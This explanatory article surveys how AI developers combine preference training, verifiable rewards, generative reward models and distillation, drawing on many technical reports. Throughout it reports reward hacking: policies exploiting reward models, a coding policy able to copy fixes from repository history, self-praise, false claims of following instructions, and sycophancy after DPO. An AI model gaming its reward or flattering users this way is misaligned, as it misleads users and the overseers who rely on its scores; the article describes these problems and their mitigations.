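OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO the year before DPO appeared, so it didn't have to choose between the two. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with labellers about as often as the labellers agreed with one another, but they didn't make this a condition for starting PPO. They judged the method by the finished policy. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. PPO lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text.

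*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta moved to online training in steps. Meta collected human comparisons in roughly weekly batches and retrained the reward models as the policy changed, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers from a policy that isn't represented in its training data. The first four versions of the chat model used only rejection sampling after supervised fine-tuning. For the fifth, Meta added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. The helpfulness reward model ordered only about 63% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons correctly, so Meta would have stayed offline if it had required 70% accuracy. The reward model did much better when raters had marked one answer as significantly better.

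Meta chose DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, largely on answers selected by a reward model, each followed by DPO. The researchers also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Training was offline within each round, but Meta refreshed its pairs between rounds with answers from the best earlier models, so this finding doesn't contradict the experiments in which online training did much better.

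Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 offline with DPO, then online with GRPO against a reward model. Its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that a reward model that scores higher on benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. During GRPO, the developers prioritised prompts on which the reward model's scores varied most. Razin and colleagues later analysed this kind of reward variance.

### When a program can check the answer

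In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers instead of a reward model, so agreement among raters doesn't matter. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs generated code against tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an RLVR environment with 2,847 training problems from programming olympiads. The software compiles the policy's C++ code and gives a reward of 1 if the code earns full credit and 0 otherwise.

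*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR because every prompt in the training data had an unambiguous check, so they did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, with GRPO and simple rules that rewarded correct answers in the right format. It didn't use a neural reward model because it was concerned that one "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed. DeepSeek also abandoned a learned model that scored individual reasoning steps, because it was hard to say what counted as a step or whether one was correct, and the reward model would have needed regular retraining.

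The finished R1 model did train on preference rewards for open-ended prompts, but only briefly. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This is the closest any of these developers has come to publishing a threshold, but it limits the length of one run, and other developers can't infer from it how good a reward model has to be.

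The non-profit Allen Institute for AI keeps preference training offline and uses online training mainly for answers that a program can check. Its Tülu 3 models and the reasoning and instruction-following versions of OLMo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025) all went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR. In a trial for Tülu 3, PPO with a learned reward model scored about as well as DPO but needed much more compute.

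*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the OLMo 3 preference data in more detail. In 125,000 of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so these pairs needed neither raters nor a reward model. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and RLVR, which rewards correct answers, didn't undo the change. Training only on pairs that GPT had judged produced less sycophancy than training only on the pairs written by the larger and smaller models. Avoiding a learned reward model therefore didn't prevent sycophancy, one of the faults most often blamed on reward models.

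Policies can exploit checking programs too, but engineers can often find the loophole and close it, whereas nobody can remove a reward model's bias toward flattery as completely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a software engineering task in which the policy could have copied the correct repair from the later history of the code repository. NVIDIA's engineers deleted that history from the training environment and blocked the commands that could download it again.

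The spread of checkable tasks also led Meta to change the order of its training stages. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta described a light round of supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems in answer quality. It said that too much supervised fine-tuning and DPO beforehand could restrict exploration during the online stage and worsen the final results in reasoning, code and mathematics, and it did not mention reward model quality as a reason.

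Qwen3's training combined several types of reward. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the first reinforcement learning stage used reasoning problems with checkable answers. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task. Rules scored some responses, a model scored others by comparing them with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored those with no reference answer.

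### Where preference training fits now

Developers who use RLVR still have to decide when to train on preferences. Lambert notes a trend towards more stages and more algorithms since InstructGPT, but developers don't agree on the order, and even NVIDIA's own models differ. The table draws on the two reports above and on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). The order for Nemotron-Cascade comes from *Coopshift* (2026), which studied its released checkpoints. "RLHF" here means online training against a learned reward model.

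| Model | Training after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, 2025 | RLHF, then instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering in turn |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | Many tasks at once, then RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Super, April 2026 | Checkable tasks at once, then software engineering, then RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Checkable tasks, then specialised teachers (one for chat, trained with RLHF), then distillation |
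| Nemotron 3.5 Super, October 2026 | Checkable tasks and RLHF together, then specialised teachers, then distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, October 2026 | Checkable tasks only |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, October 2026 | RLHF, then several stages of agent tasks |

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on software engineering separately because those attempts take much longer to generate and would have delayed everything else. It ran RLHF last, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interactions. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. NVIDIA still kept RLHF as a separate stage for Nano and Super, and combined it with the checkable tasks only for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

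*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) tested whether RLHF should include answers that the model gives without reasoning first. Including them helped training converge and slightly raised some benchmark scores, but it made instruction following much worse, so the developers left them out.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers also used RLHF to limit the side effects of RLVR. When training a teacher model for instruction following and factual accuracy, they mixed in preference data to keep the model from overfitting to the checking programs and to preserve the quality of its answers. Preference rewards and checkable rewards have different weaknesses, so each can limit the damage from the other.

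The specialised teachers in the table are copies of the model that have each trained further on one kind of task. In on-policy distillation, a single student model then learns from all of them. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of task computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The update for a token is proportional to

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})$$

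If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 20%, the difference in log probability is 0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, that token has no direct effect.

This arrangement limits the damage from a failed online run. If a chat teacher learns to exploit its reward model, the developer can discard that teacher and keep the ones for code and mathematics. But if nobody notices the exploit, distillation will pass it on to the student. While distilling the teachers into Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA also found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, so it split distillation into two stages and stopped using the coding and reasoning teachers after the first. The chat teacher supplied the training signal for 20% of prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second.

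Other developers now work in a similar way. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from more than ten teachers replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. Each teacher was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained nine teachers for its Kimi K3 model, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort.

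### Reward models that explain their scores

Open-ended tasks still need someone or something to judge the answers, and developers increasingly use generative reward models for this. NVIDIA's version for Nemotron 3 Ultra takes a conversation, two possible answers and any principles the developer wants applied. It reasons about them, then scores each answer and picks the better one. Because the principles are part of the input, the developer can change the criteria without retraining the model.

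NVIDIA built this reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself because its larger, more capable policies had become more likely to exploit weaknesses in reward models, especially smaller ones. Generative reward models that reason helped, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that "substantial failure cases still remain". Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference, but their policies were far weaker than NVIDIA's. Developers who upgrade a policy therefore can't assume that the old reward model is still good enough.

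The way a generative reward model compares answers affects both how much compute it needs and what its scores mean. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compared every pair of sampled answers to a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for 16 answers. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA instead compared each answer with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, which would take only 16. Using a fixed answer also makes scores from different points in the run easier to compare, whereas comparing the policy's own answers with each other shows only which of them is best.

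Many developers also give the reward model a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* replaces a single overall judgement with the average of these scores. A rubric makes the standard explicit, so people can read and correct it. It can still omit something important or include a criterion that is easy to satisfy without improving the answer.

Moonshot AI has used rubrics to target particular exploits. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic, a copy of the model that ranks the policy's answers by comparing them in pairs. Some of its rubrics set out general values, some apply to particular prompts, and some are meant to prevent reward hacking. The rubrics against reward hacking forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining how good the answer is. The rule against self-praise would have applied to the policy in Liu and colleagues'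 experiment that added a note praising its own refusal. For instructions that a program can't fully check, Moonshot AI also added a check for false claims to have followed the instruction.

While training Kimi K2, Moonshot AI kept updating its critic on the policy's latest answers to checkable tasks, hoping that this would also improve the critic's judgement on subjective ones. The updates give the critic reliable new information without new human labels. But they may not help with subjective tasks, since Razin and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing about judging chat from training on mathematics. Kimi K2's critic had also learned from preference data, so it should judge chat better than those models did, though probably not because of the mathematics.

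*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends generative reward models from chat to coding, search and other agent tasks, and uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't overfit to one. Like an ensemble, multiple rubrics can't correct errors that all the scores share, and the scores may share many errors if the same model applies every rubric.

DeepSeek went further in V4, replacing conventional reward models that output only a number with a policy trained both to answer and to evaluate its own answers against rubrics. DeepSeek says that this needs few human annotations and makes the scoring "highly robust", but its description of the method includes no accuracy figure and no test of whether the scores stay accurate under optimisation. If the policy has learned to treat a bad argument as convincing, it may both write the argument and reward it, so a rising score is weak evidence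 that the answers are improving.

Most existing measurements come from separate experiments, such as those of Liu and colleagues and *R-Align*, and they are not reassuring. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses reward hacking in training with rubrics. Its main rubric runs lasted 300 steps with no KL penalty, though answers longer than 4,096 tokens lost up to half a point of reward. Written reasons and rubrics make a reward model easier to inspect, but developers still have to test it against people's judgments as the policy changes.

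### Checks during the run and missing information

Developers mostly describe checks made during or after online training. After each round of RLHF for the Nemotron 3 Ultra chat teacher, NVIDIA tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. This is a sensible way to limit each round, but outsiders can't see the benchmarks, so they can't tell whether the benchmarks share the reward model's biases.

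*Rufus-Air* (2026) used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with a length penalty. Its developers recorded a reward-model score on held-out prompts every five steps and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. They had existing human preference labels for the training prompts but used them only to analyse the dataset. The same reward model seems to have provided both the training reward and the held-out score, in which case that score couldn't reveal overoptimisation.

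Trial runs can also be inconclusive. When NVIDIA continued to train Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on agent tasks, the model kept improving on a broader measure of task coverage but not on the official benchmark scores. The developers say they don't know whether a longer run would have raised those scores.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety evaluations of their finished models, but they generally don't disclose the order of their preference training stages, how accurate their reward models are, how often their raters agree, or when they stop a run. OpenAI and Anthropic published many of these details in 2022, for InstructGPT and for the assistants that Bai and colleagues trained. Since then, some of the most useful information has come out only after a failure, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. These companies may have internal thresholds for starting online training, but they haven't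 published them.
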